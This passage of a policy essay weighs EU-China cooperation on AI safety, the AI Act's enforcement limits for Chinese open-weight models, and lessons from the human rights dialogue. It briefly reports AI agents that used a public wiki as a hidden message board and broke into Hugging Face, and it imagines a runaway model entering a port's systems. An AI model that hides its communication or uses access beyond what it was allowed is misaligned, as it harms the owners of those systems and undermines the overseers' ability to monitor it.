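where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, for a model that competed with the best American ones of the time. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's rise had influenced the Commission's review of the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk, for example because the model can act with great autonomy.

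These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have longer to comply for models already on sale before the duties began, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Later amendments postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

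| | Question to the Chinese government | AI Office request to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to answer | None at present | Yes, if the law covers the model |
| Who answers | Officials, who may not know the facts | The company or its representative in the EU |
| Access to the model | Only with consent | The AI Office can demand it, including source code |
| Penalty for a false answer or none | None | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
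| Correction | Beijing decides | The Commission can order the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model |
| Main gap | Nothing compels a reply | Military use, and models that nobody offers in Europe |

The AI Office usually begins by talking to the company. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and it can hold further talks before ordering a correction. If the company offers to fix the problem during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Soviet and American commissioners also tried to settle complaints by discussion, but neither side could fine the other for an unsatisfactory answer.

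On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of these companies had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had to reply.

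The best-documented questions concern American companies. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Naval officers asked much the same questions at their yearly reviews.

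The law has gaps even for companies that cooperate. In July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog that an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). One difficulty is presumably that a model under test may not yet be on the European market.

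### Why Chinese open-weight models are harder to regulate

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish their models freely from some of its paperwork, unless a model poses a systemic risk. A powerful Chinese open-weight model is therefore formally treated the same as a closed American one.

In practice the Commission has less power over an open model than a closed one. It can order a company to withdraw a closed model, and the company can switch off access the same day. If the model is open, the Commission can tell the developer to stop offering it and ask websites to remove it, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

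Fines may not deter such a developer much either. Suppose a Chinese company gives its model away and has a worldwide turnover of 200 million euros. Three per cent of that is 6 million, so the higher limit of 15 million would apply. A fine that size would hurt, but the company might have no office or bank account in Europe from which the Commission could collect it.

A company can leave regulators' questions unanswered even when it earns a lot of money in Europe. In a case about foreign subsidies, the Commission took the preliminary view that the Chinese shopping company Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information (Sorainen, 2026). Officials were still able to carry out a surprise inspection in Ireland in December 2025. They could not do the same with a laboratory that only uploads files from Hangzhou, because it would have no premises in the EU.

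Chinese developers may also be unsure what their own government allows. Huxiu points out that about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but none of the main Chinese developers had. It warns that a company committing to the European market could run into Chinese limits on sending frontier models abroad. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get Beijing's approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities. If Chinese officials count the AI Office as such an authority, a company asked for this data could be penalised in Europe for refusing or in China for handing it over without approval.

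A government dialogue could remove this obstacle. The AI Office would still send its questions to the company, but Chinese officials could agree in advance which kinds of test reports or incident records companies may hand over without asking permission each time.

### Forty rounds on human rights

The EU-China human rights dialogue gives reason not to expect too much from scheduling talks. The EU and China began the dialogue in 1995 and held its 40th round in Brussels in June 2025. They held no rounds between April 2019 and February 2023, a period that included the pandemic and an exchange of sanctions over Xinjiang. The next round was due in China in 2026, according to EEAS's *40th Human Rights Dialogue with the European Union takes place in Brussels*, but neither side seems to have announced it by early December.

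Human Rights Watch and other organisations have repeatedly asked the EU to suspend its human rights dialogue with China. They argue that it has become a ritual in which European officials read out their concerns and Chinese officials reject them. Meanwhile, more senior Europeans can discuss trade with Beijing and say that other officials are handling human rights.

European diplomats reply that without the dialogue they would have fewer chances to raise individual prisoners' cases with the officials responsible, and suspending it would not free anyone. The dialogue has also given them some access to Tibet, which foreign diplomats can rarely visit. They went there before the 2024 round in Chongqing, according to EEAS's *39th EU-China Human Rights Dialogue* (2024).

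The critics seem right about the dialogue's results, since it is hard to name a Chinese policy that changed because of it. But the diplomats have a better case for keeping it, as long as their leaders don't use it as an excuse to stay silent elsewhere.

Talks on AI safety would have a large advantage over talks on human rights, because Chinese leaders regard outside pressure over Tibet or Xinjiang as a threat to their rule but have no similar reason to want an AI model to escape from a test. The EU would find it difficult to keep safety and human rights apart, however. European law treats threats to fundamental rights as a risk of AI and bans some forms of social scoring, and Jourova raised both extreme risks and Xinjiang on the same visit. Opening every session on testing with surveillance might keep the specialists from ever reaching the tests, but the EU couldn't drop the subject without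 leaving out part of its own law.

The human rights dialogue also shows that a forum can continue without achieving much. The same could happen to an AI forum if officials counted each meeting as a success. To make this less likely, they could start every session with the questions left unanswered at the last one and publish the number of those questions, even if they kept the answers private.

### Which features would suit Europe and China

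A working group on testing looks the most promising. Europeans already run Chinese open-weight models, so European and Chinese specialists could compare their tests on one of these models, as American and Chinese specialists could. The group could also agree on what an incident report should contain. The Europeans would bring experience from the international network of government AI testers.

Technical standards offer another starting point. The chair of the group that writes security standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, told China Economic Net that China is the group's largest partner and that Europeans want a bigger role in it (*European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance*, 2026). Standards favor some companies over others, since those whose methods are adopted save money and gain customers. But European and Chinese engineers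 already debate these matters in the same meetings.

Protecting American secrets is a more serious problem. The AI Office receives confidential documents from American companies, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Large developers were already hesitant to share information with the AI Office in March, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They would have a new excuse to withhold it if the same officials then met Chinese specialists, and Washington might cut off access again. The EU could send people who had never seen the American files and limit the group's work to open-weight models. But the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 staff in July, so it has few people to spare.

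Compliance questions should go mainly through the AI Act, because it contains written duties and a penalty, and a new dialogue would have neither. The threat of a fine can make companies less honest, however. The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's mistake risked no fine, whereas a Chinese company would have its lawyers write every answer. This is a reason to let specialists discuss incidents separately from any investigation. The legal route is still needed, because Beijing has not promised to answer any questions about its companies' models.

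A fixed yearly meeting would also be worthwhile, provided that mid-level officials could hold it without a vice premier. European leaders may prefer to focus on larger forums. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). China does not belong to the G7 and has promoted its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined in July. Neither side's preferred forum is well suited to reviewing the test results of one Chinese model, which a small bilateral meeting could still do.

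A military crisis line between the EU and China makes little sense, because European warships mostly take orders from national governments. The best argument for a line is that these ships sail in Asian waters and might one day meet an autonomous Chinese vessel, but France or Germany would then need it more than the EU would. The yearly security consultations already let the EU discuss the subject in general terms with the Chinese military.

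A civilian alert line is more plausible. If a Chinese model entered a Dutch port's computers, ENISA could receive the warning and pass it on to the Dutch response team, which would have to handle the incident. A direct message from Beijing to The Hague would skip that step and might arrive sooner. But a Chinese duty officer often won't know which of the 27 EU countries a runaway program has reached, and a single European contact point would then save time.
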